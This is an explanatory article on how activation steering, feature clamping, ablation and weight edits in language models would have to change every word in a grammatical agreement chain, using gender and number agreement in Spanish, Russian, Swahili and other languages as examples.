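# Single-feature model edits in languages with pervasive grammatical agreement

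## What are grammatical agreement and single-feature edits?

In grammatical agreement, words change form to match a property of another word, such as its gender or number. A single-feature edit is a change researchers make inside a language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots, to alter one property of the text it produces and leave everything else the same. In many languages, one property of a noun shows up on several words at once, so an edit to that property has to change all of them.

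The English sentence "The new doctor is tired" is the same whether the doctor is a man or a woman. Spanish uses *El nuevo médico está cansado* for a man and *La nueva médica está cansada* for a woman. The article, the adjective for "new", the noun and the adjective for "tired" all change, and only the verb *está* ("is") stays the same. Changing only the first three gives *La nueva médica está cansado*, a mistake that any Spanish reader would notice.

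### Controllers, targets and agreement chains

Linguists call the word that determines agreement the controller and a word whose form depends on it a target, terms the linguist Greville Corbett uses in *Agreement*, a 2001 conference paper. In the Spanish sentence, the controller is *médica* and its targets for gender are *la*, *nueva* and *cansada*. Gender is a grammatical feature, a category that words express, and its values in Spanish are masculine and feminine. Number is another feature, with the values singular and plural (some languages add a dual, for exactly two). Person, which distinguishes "I am" from "she is", is a third.

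The verb is also an agreement target, but not for gender. The grammar of the Royal Spanish Academy, RAE (2010), describes subject and predicate as agreeing in number and person, and neither of those changes when a male doctor becomes a female one. Making the doctor plural does change the verb, and *Los nuevos médicos están cansados* differs from the singular in all five words. The Spanish-teaching publication marcoELE describes number as repeated, copied information that affects article, noun, adjective and verb.

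An agreement chain is a controller and all its targets in a sentence. Geoffre and Geoffre (2026), in *Modeling Grammatical Hypothesis Testing in Young Learners*, use nearly the same term for words linked by marks of gender, number or person. They built a game in which French-speaking schoolchildren slide words up and down to change their form, for example from *petit* to *petite*, until a sentence is grammatical. The game doesn't show how many sliders are wrong, and a single wrong one makes the whole sentence wrong, just as a single wrong form does in an agreement chain outside the game.

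Most Spanish nouns have one fixed gender, often with no connection to men or women. Corbett's example pairs *un cuadro hermoso* ("a beautiful picture", masculine) with *una cortina hermosa* ("a beautiful curtain", feminine). Changing the gender of *cortina* would require a different noun. *Médico* is more convenient for an experiment because it has a feminine form, *médica*, but usage varies. *Inclusive Language and Academic Lexicography* dates the entry of *médica* into the Academy's dictionary to 1899 and examines why some Venezuelan women doctors still prefer to call themselves *médico*.

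Corbett observes that agreement, in the clearest cases, runs one way. The adjective is feminine because the noun is, never the reverse. Corbett also describes agreement as "redundant rather than informative". In *La nueva médica está cansada*, four words are marked feminine, and a listener who caught any one of them would know the doctor is a woman. This redundancy makes a mismatch possible and visible. In *Estoy cansada*, "I am tired" as a woman would say it, there is no noun or pronoun, so only the adjective marks gender and no other word in the sentence can conflict with it.

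English has a little agreement. Subject and verb match in number and person ("the doctor is", "the doctors are"), and "this" and "that" become "these" and "those" before a plural noun. Pronouns match the noun they stand for, so a second sentence about the doctor would begin with "He" or "She". Linguists disagree over whether a pronoun in another sentence is a true case of agreement. Corbett reports work that found no good grounds for excluding such pronouns, and he calls agreement within the clause the more typical kind. If the pronoun does count as an agreement target, it is the only one on which English marks the doctor's gender. *EuroGEST* (2025), a dataset for studying gender stereotypes in European languages, lists only pronouns as carrying gender in its English sentences, but lists pronouns, nouns, articles and adjectives in its Spanish ones.

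### How a language model produces a sentence

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Asked to translate "The new doctor is tired" into Spanish, a model might give *El* a probability of 80 percent and *La* 15 percent (the figures are invented). If the software picks *El*, the next run includes *El* in its input, which makes *nuevo* far more likely than *nueva*.

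Under Corbett's one-way dependence, the article's form depends on the noun, but the model has to produce *El* or *La* two words before the noun. The article in effect fixes a gender that later words may or may not match. Unedited models are good at matching it, at least in major languages. *GRUFF* (2026), a study of German pronouns, reports near-perfect agreement between traditional pronouns and the gender of the noun.

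Inside a single run, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activation. A stack of layers then revises the activation in turn. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write the revision at layer ℓ as a sum:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention + MLP

Here h(ℓ−1) is the activation after the previous layer. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, so *cansada*, at the end of the sentence, can depend on *médica* or on *La*. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a smaller network that transforms each position separately. Every layer adds to a running total, so if someone inserts a number at a middle layer, it remains in the total that later layers receive.

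Each layer computes its contribution using the weights, which are numbers fixed by training. The weights are the same for every text, whereas the model computes new activations on every run. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has about 8 billion weights in 32 layers.

Researchers look for properties of the text in directions through these activations. A single unit, meaning one position in the list of numbers, usually responds to a mix of properties rather than simply being high for feminine and low for masculine. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, cite a unit in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A direction combines many units, each with its own proportion, and often corresponds to a property more cleanly. Such a direction is a model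 feature, as distinct from a grammatical feature, which belongs to a language. Whether one model feature matches one grammatical feature has to be tested. Barez and colleagues also warn that a direction which changes a behaviour may be only one of several ways the model represents it.

### The kinds of edit

The simplest edit adds a vector to an activation:

h̃ = h + αv

The vector v points along the model feature, and the number α sets the strength of the edit. To obtain v, researchers usually run the model on texts with and without the property, then subtract the average activation for the texts without it from the average for those with it. For the Spanish doctor, v would be the average over feminine sentences minus the average over masculine ones. In a toy example, an activation has two numbers, the second of which is negative for masculine and positive for feminine. If the masculine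 sentence gives h = (3, −2), then with v = (0, 1) and α = 4, the edited activation h + αv is (3, 2), which changes the gender to feminine without changing the first number. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and adding αv rarely leaves the others unchanged.

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The most common method is to add a vector to the activations.

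One of them uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to break an activation into many model features, few of them active at once. Its training balances two demands: the features must add up to something close to the original activation, and a penalty discourages it from using many of them. Brinkmann and colleagues write the result as

x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + ε

where x is the activation, each v is a direction, each f is the amount of that direction present, b is a constant and ε is whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. To edit, they clamp one feature: they set a single f to a chosen value c, keep every other term including ε, and let the model carry on. Subtracting the old sum from the new one shows that the activation has changed by (c − f)v. Clamping is therefore vector addition with a dose that depends on how much of the feature was already there.

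A single-feature edit also leaves the model's other features active. If "masculine" and "feminine" are separate features, turning up the feminine one does not turn off the masculine one, so the edit has to outweigh it. In the toy case, a masculine feature of strength 2 produces the −2, and clamping the feminine feature at 4 overcomes it. Brinkmann and colleagues set their chosen feature to a multiple of the highest value they had recorded for it in ordinary text.

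Another method borrows from a second input. The researcher runs the model on two sentences that differ in one respect, for example "The parent near the cars" and "The parents near the cars", which call for "was" and "were". Part of the activation from one run then replaces the same part in the other. Replacing the whole activation would carry over everything that distinguishes the two sentences at that point, so a more careful version swaps only a subspace, a small set of directions thought to hold the property. If P is the projection onto that subspace and h′ comes from the second sentence, the edited activation is

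h̃ = h − Ph + Ph′

In the toy case, if the feminine sentence gives (5, 2), a full swap yields (5, 2) and swapping only the gender direction yields (3, 2). Matched pairs also allow a control. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) repeats its interventions with arbitrary words in place of the grammatically relevant ones. If an intervention worked equally well on those words, it would not be specific to agreement.

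Erasure has a different aim. Instead of turning masculine into feminine, it removes the information about gender. For a direction v of length one, the edit subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

h̃ = h − (h·v)v

The toy activation becomes (3, 0), which is neither masculine nor feminine. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) calls this operation directional ablation and lists it with vector addition as one of two popular methods. Spanish has no genderless form of *cansado*, so a model without gender information must still write the masculine or the feminine form, unless it happens to use an adjective such as *triste* ("sad"), which is the same for both.

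Subtracting twice as much reflects the activation to the opposite side, from (3, −2) to (3, 2). *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) uses a version of this to switch English verbs between singular and plural.

A weight edit, finally, is permanent. It replaces a table of weights W with W + ΔW, and the altered model behaves differently on every later run without further intervention. In a well-known method called ROME, which Barez and colleagues describe, ΔW has a particularly simple form, the product of two vectors u and k. A layer that used to turn an activation h into Wh now produces

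Wh + (k·h)u

The edit pushes the output in the direction u to the extent that h resembles k, so an input unlike k passes through almost unchanged. People mostly use ROME to change facts rather than grammar, but a new fact can still affect agreement by introducing a noun of a different gender. For example, after an edit that changes a musician's instrument from the piano to the guitar, the model should write *toca la guitarra* instead of *toca el piano*, changing the article to match the new noun.

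Steering and weight edits are closely related. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that a layer's output has the form Wh + b, where b is a fixed vector called the bias, and that adding a steering vector to the output gives the same result as adding it to b. Saving the new bias would therefore turn the steering into a weight edit. ROME differs from plain vector addition mainly because the change it makes to the layer's output depends on the input.

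### When the edit acts

Agreement spreads over several words and the model writes them one by one, so the timing of an edit matters as much as its formula. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) labels the activation with both a layer and a position in the text. Methods differ in which positions they edit. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), an early method called Activation Addition adds its vector at a single token position, while a successor, Contrastive Activation Addition, adds it at every position during generation. Brinkmann and colleagues clamp their feature only at the latest position in each step, to guard against garbled output. The study that reverses English verbs adjusts the strength token by token and makes no edit where a choice between singular and plural forms seems unlikely.

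The timing of the edit could affect the Spanish sentence about the doctor. If the edit acts only once, at the start, and changes *El* to *La*, the rest of the chain might come out feminine without further editing, because the model's ordinary grammar would make later words agree with the article. If the edit begins after *El* has been written, it would favour *El nueva médica*, while agreement with the article would favour *nuevo médico*. An edit that acts at every step avoids this conflict but could also change words that should stay masculine. If the text continues with the doctor's brother, for example, the edit might produce *su hermano está contenta*, "her brother is happy" with a feminine adjective where Spanish requires a masculine one. These are conjectures, and a strong enough model might avoid all of these problems.

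### Two ways an edit can go wrong

An edit can make a sentence incoherent. Sentence coherence means that every target in an agreement chain matches its controller in a way the language allows. *La nuevo médica está cansado* is incoherent, whatever the edit was for, because the masculine *nuevo* and *cansado* don't match the feminine *médica*. An edit that changed nothing would leave a coherent sentence coherent, so coherence has to be measured together with efficacy, the share of cases in which the edit produces the intended change. Researchers also report selectivity, the degree to which other properties stay the same. For example, an edit to gender should not make the doctor plural or put the sentence in the past tense.

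An edit can also fail between languages. It has cross-language consistency if its effect is the same whichever language a user asks in. Portuguese has a sentence with the same structure as the Spanish one, which makes it easy to see that the two properties are independent.

| Spanish after the edit | Portuguese after the edit | Coherent sentences? | Same effect in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *La nueva médica está cansada* | *A nova médica está cansada* | Yes | Yes |
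| *La nueva médica está cansada* | *O novo médico está cansado* | Yes | No |
| *La nuevo médica está cansado* | *A novo médica está cansado* | No | Yes |
| *La nuevo médica está cansado* | *A nova médica está cansada* | Only in Portuguese | No |

The second row would pass a test of coherence, and the third would pass a test of consistency. In this example, neither problem would show in English, because "The new doctor is tired" reads the same before and after the edit. The edit would show only if a later sentence needed a pronoun.

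There are reasons to expect edits to do well on both counts. A model that has learned agreement thoroughly might carry one change through the whole chain. On the second count, Brinkmann and colleagues write that one might reasonably expect edits made in one language to generalize to others. But the direction an edit uses may capture only part of how the model handles gender, and an edit strong enough to change one word may disrupt the words around it.

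No study seems to have taken sentences from an edited model and counted which words in each agreement chain still match. Brinkmann and colleagues come fairly close, but they measure efficacy with a classifier that assigns one label to a whole translation, which cannot show whether *cansada* changed to match *médica*. Most of the relevant experiments also use open models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, whose activations and weights anyone can alter, and larger models may behave differently. We can therefore only infer from related measurements whether one edit changes all the agreeing words in *La nueva médica está cansada* or only some of them.

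## How many words carry one noun's gender, and how much do languages differ?

"The new doctor is tired" is *Yeni doktor yorgun* in Turkish and *Daktari mpya amechoka* in Swahili. Neither sentence changes if the doctor is a woman instead of a man, whereas four words of the Spanish sentence do. Turkish has no gender, so *yeni* ("new") and *yorgun* ("tired") keep the same form with every noun. Swahili has several genders, and both *mpya* ("new") and *amechoka* ("is tired") agree with *daktari*, but its gender for people covers both men and women. The words that an edit to gender has to change therefore depend on which genders a language has, which nouns belong to them and which other words show gender.

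### How many languages have gender

*Number of Genders*, Corbett's chapter in the World Atlas of Language Structures, sorts 257 languages by how many genders they have. It defines gender by agreement, so a language has gender only if different types of noun require different forms of other words. Kanuri, a language of Nigeria, has separate words for "boy" (*tádà*) and "girl" (*férò*), but it has no gender because no other word changes to match them. By this definition, an edit that changes a noun's gender must also affect at least some of the words that may accompany it.

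| Number of genders | Languages in the atlas | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 145 | Indonesian, Vietnamese, Yoruba |
| Two | 50 | French, Spanish |
| Three | 26 | German, Russian |
| Four | 12 | Archi and Lak, in the Caucasus |
| Five or more | 24 | Swahili, Fula |

The chapter's text gives slightly different totals, 144 genderless languages out of 256, but on either count somewhat more than half have no gender. Large gender systems occur mostly in Niger-Congo, the African family that includes Swahili and Fula. Fula has around twenty genders, depending on the dialect. Gender is almost absent from the Austronesian family, which spreads across the Pacific. Of the 21 Austronesian languages in the sample, only Tagalog has gender, and it partly borrowed the system from Spanish.

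Grammatical gender looks more common if you count speakers rather than languages. Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Russian all have it, and each has many millions of speakers. However, Mandarin and Cantonese don't have gender, and their speakers together make up a large share of the world's population.

The number of genders in a language is a poor guide to how many words mark them. English distinguishes three ("he", "she" and "it"), as many as Russian, but marks them only on pronouns. Corbett calls this unusual and gives only one other example, Defaka, a language of the Niger Delta.

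### One sentence in four languages

The sentence "My new book fell" shows how much the length of agreement chains differs between languages. In the glosses below, M and F stand for masculine and feminine, and KI for the Swahili gender whose singular prefix is *ki-*. The counts exclude the noun.

| Language | Sentence | Word for word | Targets for gender | Targets for number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
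| Turkish | *Yeni kitabım düştü* | new book-my fell | 0 | 0 |
| Spanish | *Mi nuevo libro se cayó* | my new.M book(M) itself fell | 1 | 3 |
| Russian, present ("is falling") | *Moja novaja kniga padaet* | my.F new.F book(F) falls | 2 | 3 |
| Russian, past | *Moja novaja kniga upala* | my.F new.F book(F) fell.F | 3 | 3 |
| Swahili | *Kitabu changu kipya kilianguka* | book(KI) my.KI new.KI KI.fell | 3 | 3 |

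Spanish has only one target for gender here because *mi* is the same before masculine and feminine nouns and the verb doesn't show gender. But *Este nuevo libro rojo se cayó*, "this new red book fell", has three targets, so the count depends on the sentence as well as the language. In the plural, the sentence in the table becomes *Mis nuevos libros se cayeron*, and only *se* stays the same. In Turkish, the plural changes only the noun, from *kitabım* to *kitaplarım*.

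In Russian, verbs show gender in the past tense but not in the present. Corbett's examples are three sentences about things that lay on a table. A magazine (*žurnal*, masculine) takes the verb *ležal*, a book (*kniga*, feminine) takes *ležala*, and a letter (*pis′mo*, neuter) takes *ležalo*. In the present tense, all three nouns would take *ležit*, which shows only person and number.

The same goes for people. *Gender stereotypes in agreement processing with role nouns* (2025), a study of how Russians read sentences about professions, includes the example *Kosmetolog govorit po telefonu*, "The beautician is talking on the phone", which doesn't reveal the beautician's gender. In the past tense, the writer has to choose between *govoril* for a man and *govorila* for a woman. Changing this sentence from present to past would therefore require adding a gender that the original doesn't specify.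 Changing a sentence from singular to plural removes the gender distinction, because Russian adjectives and verbs mark gender only in the singular. In *Moi novye knigi upali*, "my new books fell", the endings on *moi*, *novye* and *upali* would be the same if the feminine noun for "books" were replaced with the masculine noun for "magazines".

Swahili repeats its gender most audibly, with a prefix on every word of the example (*ch-* is the form that *ki-* takes before a vowel). In the plural, *Vitabu vyangu vipya vilianguka*, *vi-* or *vy-* replaces the prefix on all four words. Specialists in Bantu, the branch of Niger-Congo that includes Swahili, traditionally count *ki-* and *vi-* as two noun classes, which gives about twenty classes in a typical Bantu language. Corbett treats a singular class and its plural as one gender and counts seven to ten. Under either count, it is difficult to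 edit number alone because the prefix that has to change also expresses gender.

### Sentences about the speaker

In first-person sentences such as *Estoy cansada*, the form of some words depends on the speaker's gender. A Russian man says *ja ustal* for "I am tired" and a woman says *ja ustala*. *EuroGEST* uses such sentences to test for gender stereotypes in English and 29 other European languages, and lists the word classes that can reveal the speaker's gender in each. In 20 of the 30 languages, words other than pronouns, such as nouns, adjectives or verbs, can reveal it. In six, including English, only pronouns can. The remaining four, Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish, don't mark it.

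These figures describe what each language can mark, but the sentences in the dataset show less of it. The researchers paired a masculine and a feminine version of each sentence and discarded pairs that differed in more than one word. This removed the most sentences in Slavic languages, where longer agreement chains are common. For example, "I was ready" is *ja byl gotov* for a Russian man and *ja byla gotova* for a woman. Both the verb and the adjective differ, so the researchers would have discarded this pair. The remaining pairs are useful for comparing how strongly a model associates a statement with men or women, but they can't show whether a model keeps several words in agreement, because the sentences in each pair differ in only one word.

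### How nouns get their gender

To make other words agree with a noun, a speaker has to know the noun's gender. In *Systems of Gender Assignment*, another chapter of the atlas, Corbett divides the 112 languages with gender into 53 that assign it by meaning and 59 that assign it by both meaning and form. He finds no language that uses form alone.

Kannada, spoken in southern India, has about the simplest rules for assigning gender by meaning. Nouns for men and boys are masculine, nouns for women and girls are feminine, and nearly everything else is neuter, including animals and infants. A few deities, demons and heavenly bodies are also masculine or feminine. The moon, for example, is masculine. Someone who knows what a Kannada noun means can almost always tell its gender.

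Qafar, spoken in Ethiopia and Djibouti, uses the same rule for people but sorts other nouns by sound. A noun that ends in an accented vowel is feminine, such as *karmà* ("autumn"), and the rest are masculine, such as *gilàl* ("winter"). Meaning takes precedence over sound when the rules conflict, so *abbà* ("father") is masculine even though it ends in an accented vowel.

In Russian, a noun's gender depends on its whole set of case endings. Nouns that decline like *žurnal* are masculine, those like *gazeta* ("newspaper") or *kost′* ("bone") are feminine, and those like *pis′mo* are neuter. Again, meaning takes precedence for nouns that refer to people. *Djadja* ("uncle") declines like *gazeta* but is masculine, and every word that agrees with it is masculine too.

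In Russian, the meaning of a noun for a thing hardly helps to predict its gender. Corbett lists groups of similar nouns that are spread across all three genders. A chair (*stul*) is masculine, a stool (*taburetka*) is feminine and an armchair (*kreslo*) is neuter. The words for eye, cheek and ear are likewise masculine, feminine and neuter. A noun's endings make its gender predictable, but convention determines which endings it has, and speakers learn them along with the word.

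Gender is also partly conventional in systems based mainly on meaning. Bininj Gun-Wok, a language of northern Australia, has a gender for plants that also includes boats, planes and cars, and it splits reptiles, birds and fish between masculine and feminine in no pattern that linguists have identified. Still, Corbett reports that rules of meaning and form predict the gender of at least 85 percent of nouns in every carefully studied language.

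These rules explain why an edit can switch the gender of "doctor" but not of "bridge". A doctor may be a man or a woman, and languages with masculine and feminine genders usually have some way to reflect the difference. If the edit turns the man into a woman, the rule for people requires feminine agreement, and the result is an ordinary sentence about somebody else. The word for "bridge" is masculine in Spanish (*puente*) and feminine in German (*Brücke*), and no change to the bridge itself would make the Spanish word feminine. An edit that produced *la puente nueva* would still describe the same bridge, but with a grammatical mistake in present-day standard Spanish.

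A model could get around this by choosing another noun. Russian has both the masculine *avtomobil′* and the feminine *mašina* for a car, so replacing the first with the second would switch the gender with little change in meaning. For most objects, the available substitute means something else. A Spanish model pushed toward feminine words might replace *puente* (bridge) with *pasarela* (footbridge), and the sentence would be coherent but no longer about the same thing.

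Some nouns for people keep the same gender whoever they refer to. Spanish *víctima* ("victim") is feminine even when the victim is a man, so the adjectives that agree with it are feminine too.

### Agreement that may vary

So far each noun has had one gender at a time, and every target has had to match it. With hybrid nouns, some targets follow the noun's form and others follow its meaning. The English noun *family* is singular in form but refers to several people. Speakers say "this family", never "these family", but many then continue "are coming for Thanksgiving", and nearly everyone refers to the family as "they".

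Corbett (2022), in *The Agreement Hierarchy revisited*, describes the order in which this happens. The Agreement Hierarchy has four positions:

attributive > predicate > relative pronoun > personal pronoun

Attributive targets are words inside the noun phrase, such as articles and adjectives. The predicate is the verb and whatever agrees with it, like *cansada* in *está cansada*. Relative pronouns are words like "who" and "which". When a noun allows agreement with either its form or its meaning, agreement with meaning stays as likely or becomes more likely with each step from attributive targets to the predicate to relative pronouns.

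Corbett supports this with counts from spoken English and Middle Welsh texts. The English counts come from the linguist Magnus Levin, who examined 26 nouns like *family*. The Welsh counts cover similar nouns for families, peoples and armies. The table shows how often these singular nouns take plural agreement.

| | Attributive | Predicate | Relative pronoun | Personal pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
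| Spoken American English | none | 9% | 74% | 94% |
| Spoken British English | none | 32% | 58% | 72% |
| Middle Welsh | 2% | 9% | 53% | 100% |

All three rows rise from left to right, although British speakers use plural verbs far more often than Americans do and plural pronouns less often. The column for relative pronouns is the least reliable. English "who" and "which" have no plural forms, so Levin counted "who" as plural and "which" as singular because they normally take plural and singular verbs, respectively. The American figure in that column also comes from only 43 examples. The Welsh sample is small too, with 47 predicates in all.

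The hierarchy describes proportions in a large body of text. It doesn't rule out any particular combination in a single sentence, though some languages have stricter rules of their own. It also doesn't predict which words will agree at all. German *Mädchen* ("girl") is grammatically neuter, and its articles and adjectives always are too, as in *ein nettes Mädchen* ("a nice girl"). German predicates don't show gender, but a pronoun may be either neuter *es* or feminine *sie*. A German text can therefore correctly use a neuter article and then a feminine pronoun for the same girl.

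### The Russian doctor

Agreement with the Russian noun *vrač* ("doctor") can vary even inside the noun phrase. The noun declines like a masculine one, but Russians use it for both men and women because the feminine derivative *vračixa* is colloquial and derogatory. When the doctor is a woman, the adjective and the past-tense verb can each be masculine or feminine, which gives four versions of "The new doctor arrived".

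| Sentence | Adjective | Verb | Grammatical for a woman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Novyj vrač prišel* | masculine | masculine | Yes |
| *Novyj vrač prišla* | masculine | feminine | Yes |
| *Novaja vrač prišla* | feminine | feminine | Yes |
| *Novaja vrač prišel* | feminine | masculine | No |

The only impossible combination is agreement by meaning on the adjective and by form on the verb, which runs against the hierarchy. In this case, the general tendency is a rule for individual Russian sentences. The rule also applies among the words before the noun. Gerasimova's survey *Gender mismatch in Russian*, published in the late 2010s, lists *èta novaja zubnoj vrač prišla*, "this new dentist arrived", as possible. The words for "this", "new" and "arrived" are feminine, while *zubnoj* ("dental"), the adjective closest to the noun, is masculine. A feminine adjective can't follow a masculine word for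 "this".

To find out which versions people use, Gerasimova gave more than 100 Russian speakers sentences with the endings missing. The first part of each sentence made clear that the person was a woman. In one, Tanya couldn't sleep all night, and "our responsible project manager" was preparing a presentation. On average, 68 percent of answers mixed genders, with masculine words before the noun and a feminine verb. Another 25 percent were masculine throughout, and only 4.5 percent had any feminine word before the noun.

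Feminine adjectives were apparently more common fifty years earlier. In a 1963 questionnaire with 3,780 participants, 25 percent preferred *novaja vrač* for a woman, whereas Gerasimova's survey found about 8 percent feminine adjectives. The trend for verbs is less clear. Gerasimova concludes that masculine verbs have also become more common, because newspapers of the 1960s and 1970s used feminine verbs in 95 percent of cases and the new survey found 75 percent. But only 52 percent chose the feminine verb in the 1963 questionnaire, whose method was closer to the survey's. By that comparison, feminine verbs have become more common.

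The same partial gender edit can be wrong in Spanish and acceptable in Russian. Changing only the last word of *El nuevo médico está cansado* gives *El nuevo médico está cansada*, which is a mistake. Changing only the last word of *Novyj vrač prišel* gives *Novyj vrač prišla*, the pattern most Russians in the survey chose. Changing only the Russian adjective would give *Novaja vrač prišel*, the one ungrammatical combination. A test that counted mismatched words would score both Russian results as equally bad, so it would need a list of permitted patterns for each hybrid noun.

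The feminine verb in *Novyj vrač prišla* is also the only word that shows the doctor is a woman. Most agreement is redundant, but Corbett calls this kind informative. If an edited model missed that verb, the sentence would still be grammatical, and nothing in it would show that the edit had failed.

Feminine agreement with nouns like *vrač* ("doctor") is fully acceptable only in the nominative, the case of the subject. In "I saw the new doctor", the noun is an object, so the adjective is masculine (*novogo vrača*) even if the doctor is a woman. The Russian plural has no gender distinction, so agreement there is the same for men and women. An edit that changes a male doctor to a female one might therefore change three words in one sentence and, correctly, none in the next.

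Some grammatical combinations are also easier to read than others. *Gender stereotypes in agreement processing with role nouns* measured word-by-word reading times in two experiments and collected ratings from 1 to 5 in another. Readers preferred masculine agreement even where feminine agreement was grammatical, though less strongly for professions they associate with women. They read sentences faster when the verb and adjective had the same gender than when they differed in a permitted way, but did not rate those sentences higher. For professions associated with men, feminine agreement sometimes slowed readers more than a grammatical error did. If language models learn similar expectations from text, gender stereotypes may make an edit toward feminine forms harder for "surgeon" than for "beautician".

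### Differences from noun to noun

Hybrid nouns that seem similar often differ in agreement. In Corbett's figures for spoken British English, the verb is plural in 18 percent of cases with "government", 26 percent with "committee", 37 percent with "team" and 43 percent with "family". In the *New York Times*, the figure was zero for "government" and "committee" and 4 percent for "family". Whether a plural verb sounds right, as in "the committee have decided", therefore depends on the noun, the country and the style of writing.

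Some nouns are hybrid in only some of their forms. Serbo-Croat *gazda* ("landlord") takes masculine agreement in the singular, but in the plural the words that agree with it may be masculine or feminine. An edit meant only to make the noun plural would therefore introduce a choice of gender that the original sentence didn't have.

Agreement can depend on a meaning that no word in the controller expresses. In Norwegian, *Pannekaker er godt* means roughly "Eating pancakes is good". *Pannekaker* is plural but *godt* ("good") is neuter singular, and this mismatch shows that the sentence is about eating the pancakes. If *godt* were plural too, the sentence would be about the pancakes themselves. An adjective next to the noun still agrees normally, so in *Nystekte pannekaker er godt* the word for "freshly fried" is plural while "good" remains singular.

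## What must change in a sentence when one gender changes?

For most Spanish sentences about a doctor or an engineer, you can write down the correct result of a gender edit before doing any work on a model, but it is hard to get a program to find it. In English, a list of word pairs is nearly enough. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a program that uses a fixed list to replace "woman" with "man", "she" with "he" and so on. "Her" needs extra rules because it can correspond to "him" or "his". The program uses "him" after verbs such as "gave" or before words such as "tomorrow", and "his" everywhere else.

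The same method turns the Spanish *el ingeniero experto* ("the skilled engineer") into *el ingeniera experto*, where neither the article nor the adjective matches the noun. Adding *el* and *la* to the list would turn *El ingeniero lee el periódico* ("The engineer reads the newspaper") into *La ingeniera lee la periódico*, although *periódico* is still masculine and needs *el*. The program has to identify which words belong to which noun.

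### From *ingeniero* to *ingeniera* in four steps

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that analyses a sentence, changes the gender of one noun, works out which other words must change to match, and writes their new forms. The paper's example is *El ingeniero alemán es muy experto*, "The German engineer is very skilled".

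The analysis produces a dependency tree, in which every word except the top one is attached to another word and the grammatical relation between them is labeled. Here *experto* is at the top. *Ingeniero* is attached to it as its subject, *es* as the linking verb and *muy* as an adverb, while *El* and *alemán* are attached to *ingeniero*. The analysis also gives each word a part of speech, a dictionary form and tags for properties such as gender and number.

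| Word | Hangs from | Tags before | Tags after | New form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *El* | *ingeniero* | masculine, singular | feminine, singular | *La* |
| *ingeniero* | *experto* | masculine, singular | feminine, singular (set by hand) | *ingeniera* |
| *alemán* | *ingeniero* | masculine, singular | feminine, singular | *alemana* |
| *es* | *experto* | indicative, present, singular | the same | *es* |
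| *muy* | *experto* | none | none | *muy* |
| *experto* | (top) | masculine, singular | feminine, singular | *experta* |

Once the tag on *ingeniero* is feminine, the method gives a probability to every possible combination of tags for the other words:

Pr(m) ∝ ∏ φ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ)

The product runs over the links in the tree, and mᵢ and mⱼ are the tags of the two linked words. The factor ψ favors agreement, taking a high value when the two tags go well together for that kind of link, such as the link between an article and its noun. It depends on the words' parts of speech and the label of the link but not on the words themselves, so it works the same way for *alemán* as for any other adjective in its place. Instead of writing agreement rules into ψ, the researchers trained it on thousands of annotated sentences, adjusting it to make the tags in those sentences as probable as possible.

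The factor φ discourages needless changes. It equals α, a number greater than 1, if a word keeps its original tag, and 1 if the tag changes. (This α has nothing to do with the strength of a steering vector. Raising it makes the edit smaller.) *El* has only one link, so its case comes down to a comparison. Keeping it masculine scores α · ψ(masculine, feminine), and changing it scores ψ(feminine, feminine). The article therefore changes if

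ψ(feminine, feminine) / ψ(masculine, feminine) > α

Zmigrod and colleagues set log α to 1, so α is about 2.7. If a matching article scored 20 times as high as a mismatched one (an invented figure), *El* would become *La*, because 20 is greater than α. If α were 50, the article would stay *El*. An infinitely large α would leave every word except the noun unchanged, which would produce the same ungrammatical Spanish as the list of word pairs.

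*Es* stays the same because its tags don't include gender. In Hebrew, where verbs mark gender, changing the subject's gender often requires changing the verb too.

A long sentence has too many combinations of tags to try one by one. Because a tree has no loops, a program can always find the most probable combination by passing scores from the ends of the branches to the top and back down. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the sentence's length. A separate model then writes the new forms. Given *experto* and the tags for feminine and plural, for example, it should produce *expertas*. This step, called reinflection, was 98 percent accurate in Spanish and 95 percent in Hebrew.

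### How often the method was right

Native speakers wrote the correct answers for 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences, which averaged 37 words. These results are for the simpler of two versions of the method, which did about as well as the more complex one, and they exclude the noun that the researchers changed by hand.

| | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the method's tag changes that were correct | 93% | 87% |
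| Share of the necessary tag changes that it made | 74% | 62% |
| Share of words with the correct final form | 90% | 87% |

The last row looks good mainly because most words didn't need to change. The published scores imply that only about a fifth of the tags did, so a program that changed nothing would have got about 80 percent right. The middle row is a better measure of agreement. If the method made each necessary change 74 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would complete a chain with three targets only about 40 percent of the time. The real share is probably higher because mistakes tend to cluster in difficult sentences, but Zmigrod and colleagues didn't score whole chains.

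They wanted to reduce stereotypes in language models. For Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, they took a million Wikipedia sentences, added copies with the gender switched, and trained a small model of a type older than today's chatbots. They then compared the probabilities of phrases such as *El ingeniero bueno* ("the good engineer", a man) and *La ingeniera buena* (a woman). On a logarithmic scale where 0 means equally probable, the masculine phrase was ahead by 3.7 before the copies were added and by 2.0 afterward. Across nouns and adjectives, stereotyping fell by a factor of 2.5 on average, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish.

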